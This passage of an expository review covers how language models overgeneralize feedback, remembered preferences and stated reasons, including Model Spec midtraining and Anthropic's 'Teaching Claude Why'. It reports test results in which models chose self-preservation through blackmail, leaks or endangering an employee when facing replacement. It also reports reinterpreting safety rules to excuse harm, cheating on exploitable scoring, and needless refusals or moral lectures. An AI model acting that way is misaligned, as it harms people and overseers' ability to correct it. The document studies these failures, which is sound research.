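| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

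A model that ignored all feedback would score 0 in the first two columns and 0.50 overall. Plain prompting did only slightly better, even with an instruction to apply the feedback only where it was relevant. Preference training without the stability examples did worse than ignoring the feedback. Having the model reason before answering halved the overgeneralization seen with plain prompting, but the model also followed the feedback much less where it applied.

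C3PO followed feedback somewhat less well than prompting where the feedback applied, but was much better at leaving other answers alone. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as it does when a learner decides whether to ask. On these figures, prompting would be better if following the feedback in scope mattered more than about three times as much as leaving other answers alone. The researchers tested only Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models respond to a prompt.

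### Who decided what the user meant

GPT-4 determined for which prompts the model should change its behavior, and nobody asked the people who wrote the feedback whether they agreed.

This problem is less serious than it sounds for most of the 100 pieces of feedback, because their scope is written into them. GPT-4 wrote feedback by first choosing an effect, such as "be more concise", and a domain, such as emails to a boss called Jared, then joining the two with a word like "when". The instructions for writing prompts also excluded doubtful cases. In-scope prompts had to be so clearly inside the domain that a person would always need to edit the answer, and near-scope prompts had to be so clearly outside it that a person would never need to.

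The scope of a real correction can be unclear. Suppose the user who banned emojis next asks for an email to a client. She probably wants emojis left out again if she thinks they look unprofessional, but she may not care if she banned them only because her boss hates them. Her instruction doesn't include a reason, so its wording doesn't show which is true. GPT-4 might classify the client email as out of scope, in which case C3PO would train the model to keep using emojis with clients. GPT-4 might instead skip the case as unclear, and then neither the training nor the test would cover it.

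The drug-dose reviewer's comment would be even harder to handle, because "it says what it is unsure of" doesn't specify a domain, so GPT-4 would have to choose one. If it chose medicine, C3PO would train the model not to change its answers about Bronze Age towns. The model could still get an excellent score, because GPT-4 also wrote the test prompts. The score measures how well the model learned GPT-4's interpretation of the feedback. That interpretation is nearly the same as the user's when the feedback specifies a domain, but it may be quite different when the feedback is only a reason.

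### Preferences that an assistant remembers

Many assistants now store what users tell them. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which software saves facts and preferences as text and inserts them at the start of later conversations. A preference that a user states once is therefore also in the model's input when she asks about something unrelated.

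*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the emoji example. The researchers gave ten models invented users' profiles, which included preferences for things like emojis, jokes or a nickname, and asked for formal messages to recipients such as a tax official or a bank. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Three annotators decided which preferences suited each message, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed.

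The table shows how often four of the models applied suitable and unsuitable preferences. The last two columns give the results when the prompt told the model to leave out unsuitable ones.

| Model | Unsuitable, applied | Suitable, applied | Unsuitable, stricter prompt | Suitable, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
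| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Pro barely distinguished between suitable and unsuitable preferences. A version of Mistral 7B had the lowest misuse rate of the ten models, 38.5%, but it also applied only 49.8% of the suitable preferences. Its misuse rate was low mostly because it used preferences less often, whether or not they were suitable.

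The stricter prompt worked well here, with little downside. This suggests the models could often identify a joke as wrong for a tax official but did not act on this until instructed to. However, formal letters are a favorable case because their conventions are widely known and the researchers had removed the debatable examples.

Pulipaka and colleagues looked at memories that turn up in unrelated conversations, such as details of a user's schooling in an answer about health. The median failure rate for 18 models was 53%. This is not an estimate of how often it happens in everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers went wrong. They also tested whether models used memories that would help:

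| Model | Used irrelevant memories | Failed to make full use of helpful ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 made both errors less often than the older GPT-4o, so a model can reduce one without increasing the other. A cruder solution was to pass on only the memories whose wording was sufficiently similar to the question. This could eliminate the irrelevant uses, but it raised the failure rate on helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

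### Do the newest models still do it?

Language models apply feedback outside its intended scope, at least when they write their own answers. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each of its 1,227 pairs places the same stored preference and request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer only in the first. The models either chose among four prepared replies or wrote their own. The table gives the results for five of the models.

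| Model | Chose well in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers | Wrote a suitable answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Models were much better at choosing between replies than at writing their own. Even on pairs where a model had chosen well both times, it usually used the preference in both of its written answers. Models may do better when choosing because one of the replies they are shown already sets the preference aside.

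A stricter prompt helped less than it had with formal letters. GPT-6 Astra still used the preference in both answers 54.0% of the time, and its share of fully suitable pairs rose only to 26.8%. Filtering by topic would not help, because the preference matches the topic in both situations. When Lu and colleagues gave a classifier only the preference and the request, it marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs.

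Some of these failures are debatable. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a market counter. In the second situation, her wristband has just enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told her to skip the urn and visit another shop later, which counted as a failure, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly about when the preferences applied in 200 pairs, but they judged a revised sample, not the set the models answered. The researchers also left out answers that offered one option for each situation, which a user might find helpful. The true rate of misuse could therefore be lower than the rate in the table, but only a great many disputed cases could explain success rates below 20%.

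Memory seems to cause much of the trouble. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked older models questions unrelated to the user's interests. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references when it had no memory, and between 38.0 and 77.6 with four memory systems. The memory systems retrieved entries even when none was relevant, and across the tests the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

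*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) treats deciding whether to apply a preference as a matter of inferring what the user intends, much as the pragmatic listener does in rational-speech-act models. An assistant would consider how likely a user with this preference would be to phrase the request this way if she wanted the preference applied. Users can also state exceptions, and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests of whether an assistant respects them.

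### Training on the feedback text

C3PO turns feedback into comparisons before training. Other methods train on the words directly. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, collected a model's answers together with comments on them, and trained the model to produce each answer when given both the question and the comment. Afterward, a user can put a favorable comment in front of a new question, and the model will try to write an answer that deserves it. In the ideal case:

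P(answer, given question and comment) ∝ P(answer, given question) × P(comment, given question and answer)

Suppose a model admits doubt in 25% of its answers about the child's dose. A reviewer writes "it says what it is unsure of" on 80% of those answers and, carelessly, on 10% of the others. Putting that comment before the question raises the share of answers that admit doubt to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.075), or about 73%.

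The same comment in front of "What is 7 times 8?" would push the model toward "56, though I am not certain". Whoever supplies the comment must decide each time whether it applies. Luo and colleagues did not test whether a comment about one kind of question affected answers to another. For each test question, they drew a comment at random from a pool of praise, such as "Accurate and clear", that would suit almost any problem. Their tests covered mathematics, general reasoning and following explicit instructions. On mathematics, the method did about as well as training on numerical scores, with an average accuracy of 38.7% compared with 38.4%.

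One of their results bears on carrying a reason too far. GPT-5-nano, which wrote the comments, often praised answers for being concise. When the researchers left this praise in the pool, the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. They suspect a loop in which short answers earned praise for brevity, and training on that praise made the next answers even shorter. After they removed comments about length, the answers grew longer again.

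### What developers and users have noticed

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The change did not lower any evaluation score. The company traced the increase partly to training for "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to use language playfully. One reward signal for that personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

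According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. But a third of the mentions came from outside that personality, and the habit had spread to other modes during training. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that after a verbal tic is rewarded, "later training can spread or reinforce it elsewhere". The reward was a number rather than a user's comment, but it had an intended scope, and the model's behavior changed beyond it.

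Constructed prompts reveal only the kinds of overgeneralization that a researcher has thought of. Records of real use can reveal others and show how common they are, but are less useful for explaining why they happen. To find out why goblins appeared in its models' answers, OpenAI had to go back to its training data and compare the scores of answers with and without them.

Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* also warns of "over-personalization", in which the model uses what it knows about a user to connect unrelated topics, and asks users to give such responses a thumbs down. These ratings would help Google count complaints, but they do not identify which memory was out of place or in which conversations it would have been welcome.

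Some users also change how they write prompts before any complaint reaches the developer. In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, a journalist recalls phrasing prompts carefully to avoid triggering an old memory. This is one person's account, but it suggests that an error rate would miss the effort users spend avoiding the problem, since their reworded prompts produce normal-looking answers.

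Real use can also provide evidence of what the speaker meant, which Stephan and colleagues lacked. If the user who banned emojis puts them back into a message to a friend, the assistant has applied her correction too widely. If she deletes them from an email to a client, she probably meant the ban to cover more than she said. Many people will make such edits without telling the assistant, so a developer would need permission to compare the assistant's drafts with the messages people sent.

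## Language models trained on the reasons behind their rules

A developer can explain a rule to a language model before the model sees any examples of it, whereas a user's correction comes after the model has made a mistake. Several groups of researchers tried explaining rules first in 2026, starting from a Model Spec, a constitution or a shorter list of traits describing how the model should behave.

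Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used cheese to test whether a stated reason can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. The examples were chats in which an assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. An assistant could have that preference because cream cheese is affordable, because it is associated with America, or for no reason beyond taste. The experiment used two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B:

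1. Each copy trained on machine-written documents about how the assistant should behave and why. One copy's documents explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other's explained them by pro-American values.
2. Both copies then trained on the same cheese chats, along with general examples of following instructions.
3. The researchers asked both copies about subjects that had nothing to do with cheese.

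The first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Researchers call the first step *midtraining* because it comes between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its fine-tuning.

### What the documents did on their own

A model that reads thousands of pro-American documents may become more pro-American without connecting any of them to cheese. As a control, Li and colleagues trained some models on the documents and general instructions but left out the cheese chats. These models extended the value to new subjects less than models also trained on the chats. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*, the documents also had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, not just contain both.

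Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and measured how much the documents and the chats achieved together beyond their separate effects:

interaction = score with both − score with chats only − score with documents only + score with neither

Suppose a model takes the pro-American side 30% of the time with neither the chats nor the documents, 35% with only the chats, and 50% with only the documents. If the two effects added up, a model with both would score 55%. If it scores 70% instead, the extra 15 points are the interaction, which suggests the model used the documents to interpret the chats.

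Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was borderline and five could have been zero. Llama showed the largest effect for American values but none for affordability, and Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. The team ran each version only once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so their replication is not exact. Still, it suggests that a stated reason can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples, but not reliably in models of this size.

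### Harmful acts in an unfamiliar situation

Li and colleagues also tested whether the method prevents serious misconduct. In the test scenarios, a model learns while managing a company's email that the company may replace it. The model can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger.

The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment. They trained the models on documents about this spec and then on short conversations that complied with it. None of those conversations involved running an email account. The table shows how often the models acted harmfully.

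| Model | Before this training | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. Baines and colleagues retested the published models and got 3.3% for Qwen2.5 and 10.7% for Qwen3 in the last column, so the improvement on Qwen2.5 looks solid. The documents added much less on Qwen3, since the model trained only on conversations with written reasoning scored 14.0% in the same check.

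More conversations can also make up for missing documents. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3, adding the documents gave a similar result with about a tenth as many conversations that included written reasoning. But with the largest sets of conversations, misconduct fell close to zero with or without the documents, so the test could no longer distinguish the two methods. In that case the stated reason mainly reduced the amount of data needed, though a harder test might still reveal a difference.

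The order of training could also matter. In the cheese experiment, the models were trained on the documents before they had learned to be assistants. In the safety tests, they were already assistants before this training, as one of the researchers explained in the LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*. A commenter there worried that a model with a sense of its own identity might learn only to play along with the documents.

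### Rules, reasons and subrules

Developers disagree about how much a spec should rely on reasons. Li and colleagues compared three specs that shared the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one split them into many detailed subrules. The last two were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training text for all three.

Both longer specs reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets one of its safety rules to excuse a harmful act. The Decoder gives the example of a model that treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent.

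| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse is a kind of overgeneralization. A rule against irreversible actions is meant to make the model careful about its own actions, but the model also applies it to its owners' actions. Explaining the rule made this less common, so a reason can narrow a rule as well as widen it. The court in the wheelchair case also used a reason to narrow a rule when it asked why an earlier court wanted vehicles out of the park. But the explanations also gave the models reasons to obey the rules, which could have reduced misuse without improving the models' understanding of the rules' scope.

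Li and colleagues associate the explained spec with the approach behind Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and the detailed spec with OpenAI's Model Spec, though OpenAI's document contains values as well as rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that a capable model cannot work out everything from a goal like "be helpful and safe", because people disagree about what that requires. Published rules let outsiders see whether a surprising answer was a mistake, and they force the company to make any change openly. A model also rarely knows a user's full situation, so a specific rule can give more predictable results than fresh reasoning in each conversation.

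The same article contains an unusually clear limit on a reason's scope. The Model Spec opens with OpenAI's goals, which explain the rules that follow. OpenAI wants its models to use these goals to interpret ambiguous rules. It does not want them to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, or to disobey an instruction because they think that would be better for society. The drug-dose reviewer could limit her reason similarly by writing "use this to decide what counts as admitting doubt, but don't add doubt to answers that are certain".

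Writing down a reason does not settle how a model will apply it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes experiments in which different language models judged answers using the same list of principles. The models sometimes disagreed about whether a principle applied or which answer it favored. Better-written principles increased agreement only moderately.

The form of the principle may affect how far it spreads. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends descriptions of who the model is, such as "I am risk-averse", over rules like "Whenever X, I do Y". A self-description gives the model evidence about its whole character, while a rule applies to a particular situation. Developers therefore have good reason to use self-descriptions for traits they want everywhere, and to avoid them for traits that belong only in some cases, such as admitting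 doubt.

### Teaching Claude to explain its choices

Anthropic tried similar methods on its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time.

They first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant resisted the temptation, which reduced misconduct only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about ethics and to be open with the people in charge, and removed the instruction before training. In the new responses, the assistant still resisted every temptation but was more likely to discuss its values and explain its decision. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

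The comparison suggests that the explanations caused most of the effect, though the two sets of responses may have differed in other ways. In one published example, the assistant given the extra instruction also planned to record the problem and raise it through proper channels. A stricter test would remove the explanations from the same responses and leave the actions unchanged.

The researchers worried that training on situations so close to the test would fix only the symptom. They therefore wrote a second dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. They made it in six steps:

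1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Invent a difficult situation for each section.
3. Have Claude draft the user's request.
4. Have Claude improve the request.
5. Generate a response, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section and rewrite the response to fit it better.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defense should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

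Training on 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of a word) reduced misconduct to about 1%. Training on situations that resembled the test took about 85 million tokens to achieve the same result. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader assessment of misbehavior. This is good evidence that what the model learned extended beyond the training situations, since it had practiced giving advice and the test required it to act.

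Skipping the fourth step made little difference, but skipping the sixth raised misconduct to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The last step made the responses follow the constitution's principles more closely. Kutasov and colleagues think the dataset works because it teaches ethical reasoning, but a rewrite can improve a response in many ways, so the 19% does not measure the value of the reasons alone.

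The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution mixed with stories about admirable AI systems. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results. However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude. A model can therefore generalize too little from a reason if it treats that reason as someone else's.

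### Why OpenAI found little effect

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a mostly negative result. The company made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which an AI behaves well, one on a similar amount in which an AI behaves badly, and one on neither. It then gave all three the same reasoning training, mostly in mathematics and coding.

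The version trained on good behavior did best on multiple-choice questions that resembled the scenarios, and the version trained on bad behavior did worst. On more realistic conversations, these two versions scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the version that had read no scenarios. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three had similar average scores.

These findings do not directly contradict the others, because the researchers tested different training:

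| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues, documents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | discussions of the model's own spec | discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories | scenarios about fictional AI systems |
| Later training | conversations that follow the spec | general chats, then rewards for harmless behavior | reasoning tasks, with no safety training |
| Result away from the texts | large improvement | large improvement | little difference |

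OpenAI's scenarios included the AI's reasons for avoiding the other choice, so the model was trained on some explanations. But these were a fictional character's reasons, and no later examples showed the model acting on them. Li and colleagues had found that documents alone had far less effect than documents followed by examples. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the scenarios.

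The results still conflict somewhat. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct with only 14 million tokens of stories followed by general chats, a method much closer to OpenAI's. The later training may explain the difference. Rewards for harmless behavior could strengthen what a model learned from stories, while long training on mathematics and coding might erase it. Nobody has yet run both kinds of later training on models first trained on the same texts. OpenAI's results were also not all negative, since its blackmail test favored the version trained on good behavior.

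Models can also generalize widely without being trained on reasons. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that directly rewarding beneficial traits improved behavior across many subjects and under adversarial prompts. A model that behaves well in new situations therefore may not have learned the reasons its developers wrote down.

### When examples conflict with the reason

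Baines and colleagues built a cleaner version of the cheese experiment, using invented rules that were new to every model. In it, a dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Under one policy, the Charter, the dispatcher rules out unqualified crews and then favors those that have had the least work. Under the rival policy, Coin, the dispatcher picks the cheapest crew.

Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who follow Coin. All were then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both policies required the same crew. When the policies later required different crews, the largest Charter model followed the Charter 90% of the time, and its Coin counterpart chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. These results support Li and colleagues' main finding.

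The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher violated the Charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The Charter model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time.

This is partly what Bayes' rule would recommend, even though it looks fragile. The other 8,028 assignments fit both policies equally well, so they provide no evidence for either. All 164 informative examples point to Coin. A learner who trusted the examples would have good reason to conclude that the documents were wrong or out of date. The result is worrying because developers' examples often contain mistakes. If 2% of a reviewer's comparisons rewarded confident guesses about poorly studied drugs, those comparisons could override a carefully written explanation of why doubt matters.

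Reasons gave more protection in the email scenarios. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Qwen2.5's training conversations with ones that violated the spec, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, it was 65%.

Reasons also helped only partly with rules that the training assignments left out. In another experiment, the assignments demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses. Models followed those five almost perfectly whether or not they had read the documents. For the other two, reading the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

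An experiment with an invented programming language, "Python 4", had worse results. After reading about the language, the largest model used four of its rules in 74.6% of the problems designed to test them. The model then trained on 1,024 examples, mostly programs that used four other rules, and its use of the first four fell to 49.6%.

The dispatcher models could describe the Charter throughout. The model that had been shown the 2% of conflicting assignments could recall the clauses and endorsed following them about as well as the model that had not. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning, sometimes quoted the Charter in its reasoning and then hired the cheapest crew. Asking a model for its reason is therefore a poor way to check whether it acts on that reason, just as asking shoppers why they chose the rightmost pair of stockings did not reveal the actual cause.

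### Reasons carried too far

Most of these studies measured how widely a value generalized and treated wider generalization as better. In the cheese experiment, a model scored higher whenever it chose a cheaper item, whatever the subject. This was a fair test of Li and colleagues' method, because they intended the value to be general. But someone who likes cream cheese because it is affordable may not want the cheapest painting, let alone the cheapest car seat for their child, and the score could not have detected that kind of overgeneralization.

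The safety tests have a similar weakness. Blackmail is wrong in nearly any situation a company's email assistant will meet, so a test for blackmail can hardly detect a reason that the model applies too broadly. Overly broad application would appear elsewhere, as needless refusals or moral lectures. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that first asks the user to justify the business ethically counts as a violation. A model trained on thousands of thoughtful answers to ethical dilemmas might well give that reply even if its blackmail rate were low.

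The clearest case of overgeneralization comes from Google DeepMind, whose researchers adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a list of good traits, trained the model on documents describing a Gemini that has them, and then trained it on chats that demonstrate them. The four safety tests were deliberately unlike the chats. In one, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm a delusion. Training on the chats improved results on all four tests, and training on the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the benefit of the chats.

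In an early attempt, the team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Every training example paired an unclear question with a sensible request for more detail. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

This is the 7 times 8 problem in a real model. The researchers explain that if nearly all the data shows a model doing Y in situation X, the model being trained can do just as well in training by always doing Y. They now have a language model search each dataset for patterns that recur too often, and they mix in ordinary chats. They got their best results from documents that explained when a trait should give way to something else, although they did not test that feature separately.

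Such patterns can spread without affecting a safety score, so a developer who looks only at the score would not notice them. The team found that many of its training answers opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing those answers reduced the share of the trained model's replies with this habit from 26% to 20%, but the model did about equally well on the delusion test either way.

Baines and colleagues directly tested whether an explained rule appeared in answers where it did not belong, which the cheese experiment did not measure. They asked their dispatcher models about ordinary decisions, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses, and looked for the fictional Charter's criteria in the answers. The criteria appeared at similar rates in the two Charter models they compared, one trained with conflicting examples and one without. The researchers also found that midtraining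 made models somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. The midtraining documents were about hiring crews, though, so this may be a side effect of the extra training rather than a reason being generalized too far.

Developers want to predict such spread before training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one at a time, and measured how each affected a set of 66 values. If a model acted on another value in 60% of scenarios before training and 80% afterward, the effect scored 0.5 because it closed half of the gap to 100%. A fall from 60% to 30%, half the original rate, scored −0.5.

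Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these scores (correlation 0.05), while similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value predicted them better (0.45). So a developer who reads two principles and judges them unrelated may be wrong about whether training on one will affect the other. The study covered values without attached reasons. It also did not define which effects were intended, so it measures how far the effects of training spread but not whether they were errors.

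The effects of training on stated reasons can also generalize unevenly within a single kind of behavior. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained on a constitution that included preferences for certain cheeses and for American companies, and the motives behind those preferences. The models learned the preferences almost perfectly. They also cheated less on one set of tasks with an exploitable scoring rule, but they cheated about as often as before on a set of impossible coding problems.

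A researcher could measure scope as well as spread by adapting the cheese experiment to the drug-dose reviewer. Two models would train on identical comparisons, all about poorly studied drug doses, in which the preferred answer admits doubt. Before that, one model would train on documents that explain the preference by weak evidence, and the other on documents that explain it by the harm a wrong dose can do. The table shows where each model should then reward an admission of doubt.

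| Later question | Explained by weak evidence | Explained by harm from a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Another poorly studied dose | yes | yes |
| The standard adult dose of a common painkiller | no | yes |
| The population of a Bronze Age town | yes | no |
| "What is 7 times 8?" | no | no |

Only the "no" cells would expose a model that gave credit in all four rows.
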